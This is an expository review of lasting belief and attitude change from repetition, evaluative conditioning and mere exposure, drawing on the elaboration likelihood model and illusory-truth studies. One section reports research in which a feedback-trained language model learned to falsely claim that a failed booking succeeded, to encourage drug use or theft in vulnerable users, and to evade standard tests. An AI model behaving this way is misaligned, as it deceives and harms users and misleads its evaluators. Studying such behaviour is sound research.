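# Lasting attitude and belief change from repetition, conditioning and mere exposure

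## Attitudes, elaboration and the idea of a persistence test

Attitude change is a shift in how favourably a person evaluates something, and belief change is a shift in what a person takes to be true. Psychologists have often studied them in settings where somebody argues a case, such as a speech or an advertisement, but attitudes and beliefs also change when nobody has offered a reason. Repeating something can be enough to change them, and so can pairing it with something else.

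The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than comparable new ones. Someone who has often heard that humans use only ten per cent of their brains will tend to find that claim more believable than an equally false one heard for the first time, even if they never heard any evidence for it.

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much a person likes one thing, caused by pairing it with another that the person already likes or dislikes. In the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) give the example of an employee who hands out the monthly paycheques and whom colleagues may come to like because of the money. Psychologists call the initially neutral item (here the employee) the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the liked or disliked item (the paycheque) the unconditioned stimulus (US).

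The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes from repeated contact alone. A café's customers may come to like a tune it plays every morning, even if they never listen closely and nothing pleasant happens while it plays.

Repetition, conditioning and mere exposure produce low-elaboration effects, which are changes in belief or liking that need little or no thought about reasons. These effects would matter little if they faded within the hour, but if some of them last, they count against the rule of thumb that a lasting change of mind probably had reasons behind it. The scientific support for that rule comes from a theory of persuasion that two American psychologists developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

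### Two routes to a changed attitude

Tormala and Rucker define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be almost anything, from a politician to a home town. A belief, unlike an attitude, can be true or false. Beliefs often influence attitudes, so a voter who believes that a candidate is highly qualified will usually like her more. But a person can also like a tune without believing anything about it. The illusory truth effect therefore concerns belief, while conditioning and mere exposure concern attitudes. The theory was developed around attitudes, though Briñol and Petty (2015) apply it to other judgements as well in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*.

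That theory is the elaboration likelihood model, or ELM, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out as seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the merits of what a message says. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish it from mental effort by comparing two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the material and checks each answer against it. The other does not know the material, and reasons that the answer is unlikely to be "c" because "c" was the answer to the last two questions. The second student may be working hard, but is not thinking about the merits of the answers.

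How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. Faced with a tax reform, one citizen reads up on it, consults tax lawyers and recalculates a year's tax under the new rules, while another backs the plan because the Treasury Secretary seems trustworthy. The first has taken what the model calls the central route, on which attitudes change through scrutiny of the arguments. The second has taken the peripheral route, on which attitudes change because of a cue, either a pleasant feeling that becomes associated with the proposal or a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them.

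A 1981 experiment shows how researchers tell the routes apart. As Briñol and Petty recount it, students read a proposal for a new exam policy on their campus. Some learned that it would start the next year and so affect them; others learned that it would start in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the source had either high or low credibility. Students who expected the policy to affect them found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones, and the source's credibility made no difference. For the other students, only the source's credibility mattered.

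Petty and Cacioppo place conditioning and mere exposure at the low end of the continuum. In the classic experiments on both, people saw nonsense syllables or briefly flashed polygons, so there was no argument to think about. Outside the laboratory, an observer who sees only the message cannot be sure which route its audience took. Repeating a message that contains arguments gives people more chances to think about them, and Briñol and Petty note that this makes strong messages more persuasive and weak ones less so. A rugged landscape in a cigarette advertisement is only a cue for an older non-smoker, but it may be the most relevant information on the page for a teenager who smokes to look tough.

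### Why careful thought should make a change last

When Petty and Cacioppo reviewed earlier studies in the 1970s, they noticed that attitude changes seemed to last longer when they followed careful thought about a message than when they followed from a cue such as an attractive speaker. They turned this observation into a prediction in their seventh postulate: attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments will last longer, guide behaviour more and resist counter-persuasion better than changes that come mostly from cues.

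The explanation involves memory. To weigh an argument, a person has to recall what she already knows about the subject and compare the new claim with it. She repeats this for each argument, and each repetition strengthens the links between her attitude and the knowledge that supports it. A person who relies on a cue may do this only once, when she notices that the speaker seems trustworthy and becomes slightly more favourable to the proposal. Weeks later, the person who weighed the arguments can recall her attitude more easily than the person who relied on the cue, and she has reasons from which to reach the same view again or defend it under attack. Petty and Cacioppo add that people who remember having thought hard may trust their conclusion more, and so be slower to give it up.

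The prediction concerns people who met the same message and changed their attitudes by the same amount, some with much thought and some with little. Briñol and Petty review experiments in which such equal changes later differed as predicted. But the 1986 chapter contains two qualifications that matter when inferring from an attitude's persistence how it was formed. Attitudes from the peripheral route may also become persistent, although this should take more exposures to the message and the cue. A change can also start on one route and continue on the other. For example, a voter whom campaign posters have nudged towards a candidate may take more interest in her after voting for her, and so acquire reasons for a preference that began without them.

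Even so, persistence understandably came to look like a sign of reasoning. Nobody can watch another person deliberate, and people's own reports of why they changed their minds are unreliable, but it is easy to ask them the same question again a month later. If thoughtful changes are the ones that last, the second answer seems to reveal how they arrived at the first.

### Persistence, resistance and survival under reflection

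A change can be durable in three senses, which the rule of thumb does not distinguish. Persistence is how much of a change remains after a stated time without further influence. Resistance is how well a changed attitude withstands a later attempt to change it. Survival under reflection is whether a change remains once the person has thought about it and knows what caused it.

Psychologists often combine persistence and resistance. Tormala and Rucker treat them together as the durability of an attitude, which along with its impact on thought and behaviour makes up "attitude strength". Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that this label hides too much, because strength is only an umbrella term for separable outcomes that have different causes and arise through different psychological processes.

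Tormala and Rucker describe work from the 1960s in which people agreed very strongly with truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth daily, but gave way easily when someone argued against them, because they had no practice in defending these beliefs. Such a belief can last from childhood to old age if nobody challenges it, so it can be highly persistent despite having very little resistance.

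An attitude can also persist without being able to survive reflection. Tormala and Rucker imagine a consumer called Sam who warms to a new beer after seeing an advertisement with an attractive spokesperson. If Sam never thinks about it again, the liking might last for months. But if Sam suspects that the spokesperson's looks are behind it, and decides that looks are a poor reason to buy beer, the liking shrinks at once, even without any criticism of the beer. It is just as ordinary for a reader to follow a sound argument about pension saving, accept it knowing full well where it came from, and forget it by the following month.

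Reflection also does not always remove a bad influence, because people must want to correct their bias. Tormala and Rucker report a 1998 study in which students at Ohio State University rated a job candidate lower if the candidate came from the rival University of Michigan. An instruction alerting the students to the possible bias eliminated it. After Ohio State lost badly to Michigan at football, however, students ignored the same instruction and said they had made no effort to follow it.

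Researchers compare changes across different rating scales using the standardised effect size d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If repeated claims score higher than new ones by d = 0.4 today and d = 0.2 a month later, half of the effect has persisted.

### From a prediction to a test

The persistence test is the proposal to treat a change as reasoned, or as legitimate, if it lasts over time or under reflection. In the version that concerns time, it rests on this inference:

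1. Changes that come from careful thought last.
2. This change lasted.
3. Therefore this change came from careful thought.

Inferring careful thought from a lasting change is deductively invalid, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Rain wets the pavement, but a wet pavement doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. The conclusion would follow only if nothing except careful thought could make a change last, and no proponent of the ELM holds that. Tormala and Rucker state that strong attitudes can form without much elaboration, and their review suggests several ways this could happen. Attitudes with a more emotional basis shift less over time, even after researchers allow for how extreme the attitudes are. Stating an attitude repeatedly brings it to mind faster and makes people surer of it. People also become surer when an experimenter merely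 tells them that they have listed more thoughts on an issue than most others did. Greater certainty usually goes with greater stability, though for people with mixed feelings it can go with less.

What survives is an argument from probability. Persistence is evidence of careful thought to the extent that thoughtful changes last more often than other changes do. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds of thought, given that the change lasted = prior odds of thought × (chance that a thoughtful change lasts ÷ chance that any other change lasts)

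Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of thoughtful changes and 20 per cent of other changes are still present after a month. The ratio is 3, so if a change was equally likely to be thoughtful or not, finding it still present after a month raises the probability that it was thoughtful from 50 to 75 per cent. If both kinds lasted equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The true ratio, and therefore the test's error rate, depends on how long low-elaboration effects actually last.

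Even if persistence were a reliable sign of thought, it would not show that an attitude change was legitimate. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration from biased elaboration, in which a person thinks hard but mainly in one direction. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents, for example, have a strong stake in the answer. Careful thinkers may also start from false information that someone gave them deliberately. Their conclusions could last for years and pass the test.

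### Why the question arises for AI systems

Much current writing on AI and manipulation borrows the ELM's vocabulary. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which works through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, with manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses scrutiny. Its example of manipulation is emotional framing that acts through peripheral cues. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One influential proposal uses hiddenness as the criterion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that this condemns some influence that seems legitimate and misses some that is manipulative.

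A designer's intentions are no better a guide, because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces answers, people (or programs standing in for them) score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An answer can score well by being correct, but also by flattering the user or concealing a failure, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases. The system may therefore learn to exploit a mental shortcut that nobody designed it to exploit.

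Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this in simulation by taking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, and training it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to such tactics, the model learned to identify them from cues about their character and behaved properly with the others. The researchers had designed the feedback to reward these tactics, but the tactics emerged in training. Standard tests for flattery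 and toxic language often found no problem.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can teach a model, but not how far or for how long real people's attitudes would move. Evidence from deployed products is less precise but consistent with the experiment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple studies have found that AI products optimised for engagement can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how social media algorithms that learn to predict engagement also learn to amplify quick reactions, such as outrage and envy, at the expense of what users would prefer on reflection.

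If neither the designer's intentions nor the system's test results settle whether influence was fair, a natural alternative is to ask whether the change in the person holds up. Kanwal and Tran (2026) move toward such a test in *Constructive Alignment*. They want AI developers to govern how their systems shape people's preferences over time, and to keep those changes "reflectively endorsed" and bounded against manipulation. Their standard is close to asking whether a change survives reflection. Whether it lasts over time would be far easier to measure, but Petty and Cacioppo expected that cue-based attitudes would need only more exposures to last. A system that people consult every day could therefore produce lasting change without giving them any reasons.

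## Repeated claims: how repetition raises belief and how long the rise lasts

Repeated trivia are a good way to test Petty and Cacioppo's expectation that cue-based changes need extra exposures to last. Reading "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" a second time gives the reader no new evidence, so any rise in belief has to come from the repetition. Psychologists have measured such rises since 1977 but have paid much less attention to how quickly they fade.

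### The standard experiment

Researchers deliberately use obscure statements in these experiments. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, used 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects that were unlikely to be familiar to most college students. Some were true, like the one about lithium, and others were false, such as a claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In three sessions held two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, but did not change for the others.

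Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements, usually once each, often while doing a small task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which follows immediately or up to several weeks later, they rate the truth of the old statements mixed with new ones. Careful experimenters also rotate the statements, so that each one is old for some participants and new for others. This prevents the old statements from getting higher ratings merely because they happened to be more plausible.

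*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), the first meta-analysis of the effect, pooled the results of many studies and distinguished two ways to measure it. The between-items measure compares ratings of repeated and new statements at the test. The within-items measure compares a statement's rating at the test with its first rating. Suppose someone rates the giraffe claim 4.0 on first reading and 4.4 a week later, when new claims average 4.1. The within-items effect is 0.4 points and the between-items effect is 0.3. Only the within-items measure requires people to judge truth during the exposure phase, which complicates the evidence about time.

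Across 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of about d = 0.5 between items and 0.4 within items. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples, of 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64 per cent of new ones.

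Ye and colleagues had good reason to correct their figure for the tendency of small studies with weak results to go missing. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued the literature up to February 2020 and found that 124 of the 129 studies reporting an overall test of the effect (96 per cent) had detected it. Many of the samples were so small that even a real effect would rarely be detected this often, so some failures have probably gone unpublished.

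### Why repetition raises belief

Hasher and colleagues thought that people who cannot check a claim treat how often they have heard or read it as a sign of its truth. Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms for the effect of repetition, which lead to different predictions about how it changes over time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) set out some of these predictions in *The Trajectory of Truth* before testing them.

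On the recognition account, people believe a repeated statement more because they recognise it. *Dispelling illusions of truth* (Henderson, 2021) describes a 1979 study in which truth ratings depended more on whether participants thought they had seen a statement before than on whether they really had. In a 1985 study, hearing only a topic, such as a hen's body temperature, made a later statement about it seem truer. People recognise less as time passes, so on this account the effect should shrink. Recognition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because repetition also raises belief in statements that people do not remember encountering.

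The most widely accepted explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease with which something is perceived or understood, which psychologists also use to explain why familiar things become more likeable. A sentence is easier to take in the second time. Ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth and are misled when it comes only from repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments without repetition in which people believed statements more when the font was easy to read or the speaker easy to understand. According to Ye and colleagues, researchers have reversed the illusory truth effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood.

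Fluency is greatest just after a first reading, so this account also implies that the effect shrinks over time. But people who notice that a sentence reads easily only because they saw it five minutes ago may discount that ease. The effect would then be weak at first and stronger later, provided that people forget the first reading sooner than they lose the ease it gave them.

According to the source dissociation account, people remember what a statement said but forget where they met it. A claim that a participant read in an experiment then seems like something she picked up elsewhere, perhaps from a better source. Forgetting a source takes time, so the effect should grow with delay, which is the opposite of what the recognition account predicts. Henderson's thesis notes two difficulties with source dissociation. The effect already appears within minutes, and it appears in people who correctly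 remember that the statement came from the experiment.

The newest account is the referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom published in 2017. According to this theory, readers judge a statement by how well its ideas fit together in memory. Most people already link "student" with "teacher", but not "sailor" with "secretary". Reading a sentence that joins two unconnected ideas creates a link between them, and rereading it strengthens the link, so the sentence becomes more coherent and easier to process. If these links weaken as other memories do, the rise in belief should fade too.

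If fluency is the right explanation, a participant who rates a claim about giraffes as true after a month may have held no view on it in the meantime. The lasting trace in memory makes the sentence easier to read, and the participant forms the judgement of truth when the sentence reappears. This complicates tests of persistence, because the obvious way to check whether a belief has lasted is to present the claim again, which may itself revive the effect.

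### More showings, more belief

In Henderson and colleagues' map of the research, 85 per cent of studies showed a statement only once before the test. People encounter a politician's slogan or an advertisement far more often, so Hassan and Barber ran two online experiments with more repetitions.

In the first experiment, participants saw 50 trivia statements one at a time, in random order, for four seconds each. They saw some statements once and others three, five, seven or nine times, and after each showing they rated how interesting the statement was at that moment. A week later they rated the truth of these 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The second experiment used up to 27 showings. All the statements were true, so that nobody would leave the study with a new false belief.

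| Showings a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean truth rating, experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Mean truth rating, experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

A single showing produced about half of the total rise in both experiments (0.51 of 0.93 points in the first and 0.62 of 1.23 in the second). Going from 9 showings to 27 added only 0.09 points, which could easily be due to chance.

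Hassan and Barber describe the rise as logarithmic, meaning that each further showing adds less than the one before. For each participant, they correlated truth ratings with the number of showings and with the logarithm of that number plus 1 (zero has no logarithm). The correlation with the logarithm was stronger in both experiments, averaging 0.52 against 0.46 and 0.56 against 0.47. The logarithm is still only a rough description, because a logarithmic curve fitted to the five average ratings in the second experiment gives a gain of 0.23 points from the first showing, but the actual gain was 0.62. Ratings also flattened more after nine showings than the curve predicts, and Hassan and Barber remark that they seem to approach a ceiling there.

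Hassan and Barber's samples were small because many participants dropped out or were excluded. In the first experiment, 153 people consented, 95 finished the long opening session, and 51 remained after the second session and the attention checks. People who complete 250 trivia ratings may not be typical. However, the overall pattern agrees with earlier work, including a study of rumours that readers saw up to nine times. In an older experiment with six sessions, the researchers concluded that only the first repetition matters. Hassan and Barber also found few reliable differences between neighbouring conditions, but they concluded that the later gains exist and are too small to detect one step at a time.

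Repetition can also reduce belief. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people read a newspaper interview that repeated a sentence about microcredit reducing poverty up to seven times. The repetition increased belief in the sentence, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced belief. Trivia shown on a plain white screen doesn't arouse this suspicion, so the figures above may overstate how much a campaigner could raise belief through repetition.

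In Hassan and Barber's experiments, nine quick showings could leave a gap of about one point on a six-point scale after seven days, among people who had only rated how interesting the sentences were. Neither experiment can show whether extra showings slow the fading, because all the showings took place in one session and everyone took the test a week later.

### How long the rise lasts

For a decade, the standard view was that the delay between exposure and test makes no difference to how much repetition raises belief. Dechêne and colleagues grouped the studies they reviewed by length of delay and found almost the same between-items effect in each group. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with far more studies and a correction for missing results.

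| Delay between exposure and test | Dechêne and colleagues (between-items d) | Ye and colleagues (g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | counted with "within a day" | 0.46 |
| Within a day | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Within a week | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Longer | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The newer figures look more like a decline, but it is uneven and the estimates are imprecise. For delays of more than a week, the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.44. After Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, the only statistically reliable difference between delays was in the opposite direction to a decline. Tests on the same day gave a smaller effect than tests later in the same week.

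Henderson, Simons and Barr followed the same people for a month. They chose 128 trivia statements, half true and half false, that British volunteers had rated close to the middle of a seven-point scale in an earlier check. Participants first read 64 of these and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport. They then rated 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones straight away, and did the same with fresh sets after a day, a week and a month. Each old statement appeared in only one of the four tests, so the delayed ratings reflect a single earlier reading. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and analysed data from 567 people, 507 of whom contributed data at one month.

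| Delay | Old statements | New statements | Gap | Share of the immediate gap | People who rated old statements higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% | 72% |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% | 71% |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% | 61% |

The effect was still statistically reliable after a month, but it had shrunk by about four fifths, with more than half of that loss in the first day. Ratings of new statements stayed practically the same throughout, so the gap narrowed because ratings of the repeated statements fell. The percentages do not depend much on how the rating scale is treated. Henderson and colleagues based their main tests on a model that does not assume equal distances between the seven points, and its estimates imply that 54, 36 and 19 per cent of the effect remained.

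The pattern fits explanations based on recognition and fluency. It counts against source dissociation, under which the gap should have widened over time. It also counts against the idea that people discount fluency when its source is obvious, because the gap was largest right after the first reading, when the repetition was easiest to notice.

Older participants seemed to lose the effect faster. Using a statistical model, Henderson and colleagues estimated that the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over a month for a 50-year-old, and from 0.59 to 0.18 for a 25-year-old. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers want it replicated before anyone relies on it.

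The formula for the persistence test needs the proportion of individual unreasoned changes that last a month, but the 21 per cent is an average over many people and statements. It could mean that one change in five lasted in full, or that every change shrank to a fifth of its original size. In the first case, a month-long persistence test would wrongly pass one change in five, while in the second a strict test might pass none. We cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth, because nobody rated the same old statement twice.

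### Why the meta-analyses and the longitudinal study disagree

Imprecise estimates explain part of the disagreement. The confidence intervals of Dechêne and colleagues run from 0.39 to 0.57 for tests within a day and from 0.36 to 0.59 for delays of more than a week. These intervals are consistent with the effect falling by about a third, but not by four fifths.

A larger problem with comparing across studies is that those with different delays usually differ in other ways too. Participants in Hassan and Barber's experiments and in Henderson and colleagues' longitudinal study all rated statements they had seen once, a week earlier. The gap was 0.51 and 0.62 points on a six-point scale in Hassan and Barber's experiments, and 0.27 on a seven-point scale in the longitudinal study. The results therefore differed by a factor of about two, nearly as much as the effect shrank in the longitudinal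 study between the immediate test and the one a week later. Henderson and colleagues' map lists 55 tasks or combinations of tasks for the exposure phase and 19 ways of measuring truth, and this much variation could easily hide an effect of delay.

One of these differences, whether participants judged the truth of the statements during the exposure phase, is especially likely to hide a decline. They did so in about a fifth of the studies in the map. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.10 when participants made such judgements, against 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. They add that this reduction appears mainly when the test follows soon after exposure, and wears off after about two days. Early truth judgements therefore lower the results at short delays but not at long ones. If the underlying effect fades over the same period, the two trends partly cancel, and a pooled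 average can look flat across delays.

Dechêne and colleagues' within-items measure, which always involves an early truth judgement, gave d = 0.25 for tests within a day, 0.44 within a week and 0.44 after longer delays. The rise could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if early judgements suppress the effect of repetition for a day or two.

Missing results could also hide a decline. If the true effect after a month is small, a modest experiment will reach statistical significance only when chance inflates its result. If journals also print mostly significant results, the published effects at long delays will be too large. This bias is smaller at short delays, where the true effect is big enough to detect without luck. The two meta-analyses are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues' corrected figure for delays beyond a week is about half the older one, while their figure for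 immediate tests is close to what Dechêne and colleagues reported for the first day. Ye and colleagues also had many newer studies, though, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

Experiments that test more than one delay avoid most of these problems, but there are few of them. Dechêne and colleagues had only three, all with delays of a week or more. Henderson and colleagues describe two later ones that contradict each other. A 2014 experiment found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week. A 2017 experiment, with different people at each delay, found a larger effect after a few minutes (1.34) than after a week (0.76), measured on a variant of d for paired ratings.

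The longitudinal study is much larger than most studies in this literature, but everyone took its four tests in the same order, so the one-month test was also everyone's fourth. By then some participants may have worked out that old statements kept returning and grown wary of anything familiar. Ratings of new statements held steady, which shows that people did not become more sceptical in general but does not rule out suspicion of familiar statements in particular. In the 2017 experiment, the participants tested at one week had not been tested before, and the effect kept 57 per cent of its initial size, compared with 40 per cent after a week in the longitudinal study. It seems likely that the effect of a single reading does fade and that the longitudinal study gives the best available figures for how fast, though it may somewhat overstate the speed.

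### Beyond trivia

Three quarters of the studies in the map used trivia statements. Trivia suit experimenters because people seldom have a stake in whether they are true, but people usually do have a stake in the beliefs that matter in politics or health.

Repetition appears to raise belief less for news headlines. Ye and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.17 for items in the form of social media headlines, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. They suggest two reasons for the difference. Misinformation researchers often use existing headlines without selecting ones that readers are unsure about, and the look of a social media post may make people wary. For opinions and marketing claims the estimate is 0.47, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 12 results.

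Reviewers disagree about whether repetition raises belief in absurd claims. Hassan and Barber cite a 2019 study as evidence that it does, even for statements like "The earth is a perfect square". Ye and colleagues cite research in which repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements. Knowing the right answer protects people somewhat from the effect of repetition, though less than one might expect.

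Repeating a claim raises belief even when the wording changes. The average effect was 0.63 in experiments that reworded a statement but kept its meaning, against 0.36 for exact repetition. With only 16 results for reworded statements, the difference is not reliable, but there is no sign that rewording weakens the effect. This matters outside the laboratory, where people usually hear the same claim from different sources and in different words.

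The evidence on how long the effect lasts is narrower than the evidence on its size. Henderson and colleagues doubt that we can assume the decline they measured also applies to subjects on which people already hold strong beliefs. The effect might fade more slowly for a political headline than for a fact about giraffes, because readers have reasons to think about the headline again, or it might fade faster, because they soon meet opposing claims.

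### Beyond a month

Very few studies have tested people more than a month after exposure. Henderson and colleagues' map covers 181 studies, some of which tested people more than once. Of the 220 test stages, all but 12 fell within a month of exposure. Ye and colleagues searched for work up to February 2025, but their longest delay category includes everything over a week and holds 41 of their 366 results.

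Later authors often cite a 1996 paper by Brown and Nix to show that the effect lasts for months, but by Henderson, Simons and Barr's account, its evidence for this is weaker than those citations suggest. One of its studies found no difference between delays of a week and a month. In the other, the effect appeared for false statements after a week but not after one or three months.

Without good long follow-ups, one can only extend the curve from the shorter delays, and the answer then depends heavily on which curve one picks. Two common choices for forgetting are a logarithmic curve and a power curve. Neither can include the immediate test, because the logarithm of zero does not exist and a falling power curve is infinite at zero. Fitting each to the gaps at 1, 7 and 30 days by least squares (on logarithms, in the case of the power curve) gives:

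logarithmic: gap = 0.397 − 0.073 × ln(days)

power: gap = 0.415 × days^(−0.295)

| Delay | Observed gap | Logarithmic curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 7 days | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 30 days | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 180 days | – | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 365 days | – | below zero | 0.07 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first month. The logarithmic curve fits the data slightly better, but three points are too few to choose between them, particularly as each gap has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 scale points. At six months the curves differ by a factor of about five. On the logarithmic curve 3 per cent of the immediate effect remains, which is practically nothing, while on the power curve 13 per cent remains, which is still two thirds of the gap at one month.

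The logarithmic curve also reaches zero after about 230 days and then turns negative, which would mean that people eventually believe repeated statements less than new ones. It must therefore fail at some point, though it might be accurate enough until then. A six-month test with about 500 people could probably distinguish between the two forecasts, since they differ by two or three standard errors.

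Both forecasts assume that people read a claim once and never meet it again, but people meet popular claims repeatedly. The original experiment by Hasher and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. Its sessions were two weeks apart, and belief in the repeated statements was higher in the third session than in the second. At that spacing, each new encounter raised belief by more than it fell between encounters. Hassan and Barber also mention preliminary results from their laboratory in which spreading out the repetitions raised belief more than bunching them together. Henderson's thesis treats the interaction between the number of repetitions and the time between them as an open question. For a claim that people meet every two weeks, that interaction may matter more than the decay curve.

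## Evaluative conditioning: liking acquired from paired stimuli

A trivia statement that people have read once keeps only about a fifth of its extra believability after a month. Liking that comes from evaluative conditioning (EC) can last much longer. In the 1980s, psychologists at the University of Leuven changed how much students liked certain photographs and found the change almost intact two months later. But when other researchers used conditioning to shift racial preferences, the shift disappeared within days. The difference probably depends a lot on whether people already held an attitude before the pairing began.

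### One experiment from start to finish

In *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1989) ran the Leuven experiment with 32 students, one at a time. The students thought it was about depression. An experimenter attached electrodes to two of their fingers and told them that skin responses to pictures might help doctors diagnose it. This gave the students a reason to look at pictures without suspecting that the experiment was about their likes and dislikes.

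Each student first sorted 70 colour photographs of faces on a scale from −100 (very disliked) to +100 (very liked). The three faces she liked most and the three she liked least became her unconditioned stimuli (USs), and faces she had rated close to zero became her conditioned stimuli (CSs). The experimenter paired three of these neutral faces each with a liked face, three each with a disliked face, and three each with another neutral face as a control.

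In the pairing phase, a projector showed a neutral face for one second. Its partner appeared four seconds after the neutral face came on, also for one second, and an eight-second pause followed. Each pair appeared ten times in random order, which took about 20 minutes, and the students only had to watch. They then rated the neutral faces again. In the extinction phase that followed, the neutral faces appeared five or ten more times without their partners, and the students rated them once more. Two months later, 31 of the 32 students returned for a last rating.

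| Mean rating of the neutral faces | Partner liked | Partner neutral | Partner disliked | Gap between liked and disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pairing | 4.1 | −0.3 | −4.4 | 8.4 |
| After pairing | 20.4 | 4.7 | −10.1 | 30.5 |
| After extinction | 22.3 | 6.3 | −6.8 | 29.1 |
| Two months later | – | – | – | 28.9 |

The 8.4-point gap before pairing came from the selection of faces. When a student had rated fewer than 12 faces at exactly zero, the experimenter paired mildly liked faces with liked ones and mildly disliked faces with disliked ones. Pairing therefore added about 22 points to the gap, on a 200-point scale. Ratings of the control faces also rose by 5 points, although these faces had not been paired with anything pleasant. Baeyens and colleagues compare this rise with the mere exposure effect.

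The experimenter paired pictures that looked alike, judging by eye, because earlier work had suggested that conditioning works better with similar pictures. But a student may come to like a neutral face that resembles her favourites just from seeing it repeatedly, whatever picture follows it. The control faces do not rule out this explanation, though random matching would have.

The basic effect does not depend on this experiment, however. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58), close to the figures for repetition and belief. About 70 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, so the average covers some procedures that work very well and others that hardly work. Effects were larger when people knew which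 items had been paired and when they could consciously see the US. They were also larger in people's own ratings than on implicit measures, which gauge liking indirectly, for example from response speed.

### What people learn from a pairing

Psychologists disagree about what happens in those 20 minutes, and their explanations lead to different expectations about how long the result should last.

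According to associative accounts, seeing two things together automatically links them in memory, without any intention to learn. Baeyens and colleagues held a view of this kind and distinguished this process from learning that one event signals another. Someone who receives a shock after every tone learns to expect shocks, and the fear subsides once the shocks stop and the expectation turns out to be wrong. Someone who has come to like a face expects nothing in particular that later events could prove wrong, so the liking should last until something new changes it. Associative theorists disagree about whether the link runs from the CS to a memory of the US or directly to a feeling. If it runs to a feeling, a person could forget the US altogether and still like the CS.

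On propositional accounts, people form a belief about how the two items are related, such as "this brand goes with those pleasant pictures", and their liking follows from that belief. Being told about the pairing can be enough. In 2006, De Houwer told participants that certain nonsense words would later appear with pleasant photographs, and they favoured those words on an implicit measure before seeing any pairings. Such liking should last as long as the person holds the belief and considers it relevant, and new information about the relation should be able to change it quickly. Bar-Anan and Balas caution that the propositional account is a family of models, and that no specific model explains exactly why and how co-occurrence leads to liking. This makes it hard to derive a precise forgetting curve from the account.

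Many current theories focus on memory. According to *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025), most of them hold that a person who sees a pairing forms a memory trace of it, keeps the trace, and retrieves at least part of it on meeting the CS again. What the person retrieves then influences their judgement. According to these theories, conditioned liking should fade as retrieval becomes harder, and anything that helps memory should help it last. Spacing the pairings out over time seems to help, as Ingendahl and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which it produced larger effects.

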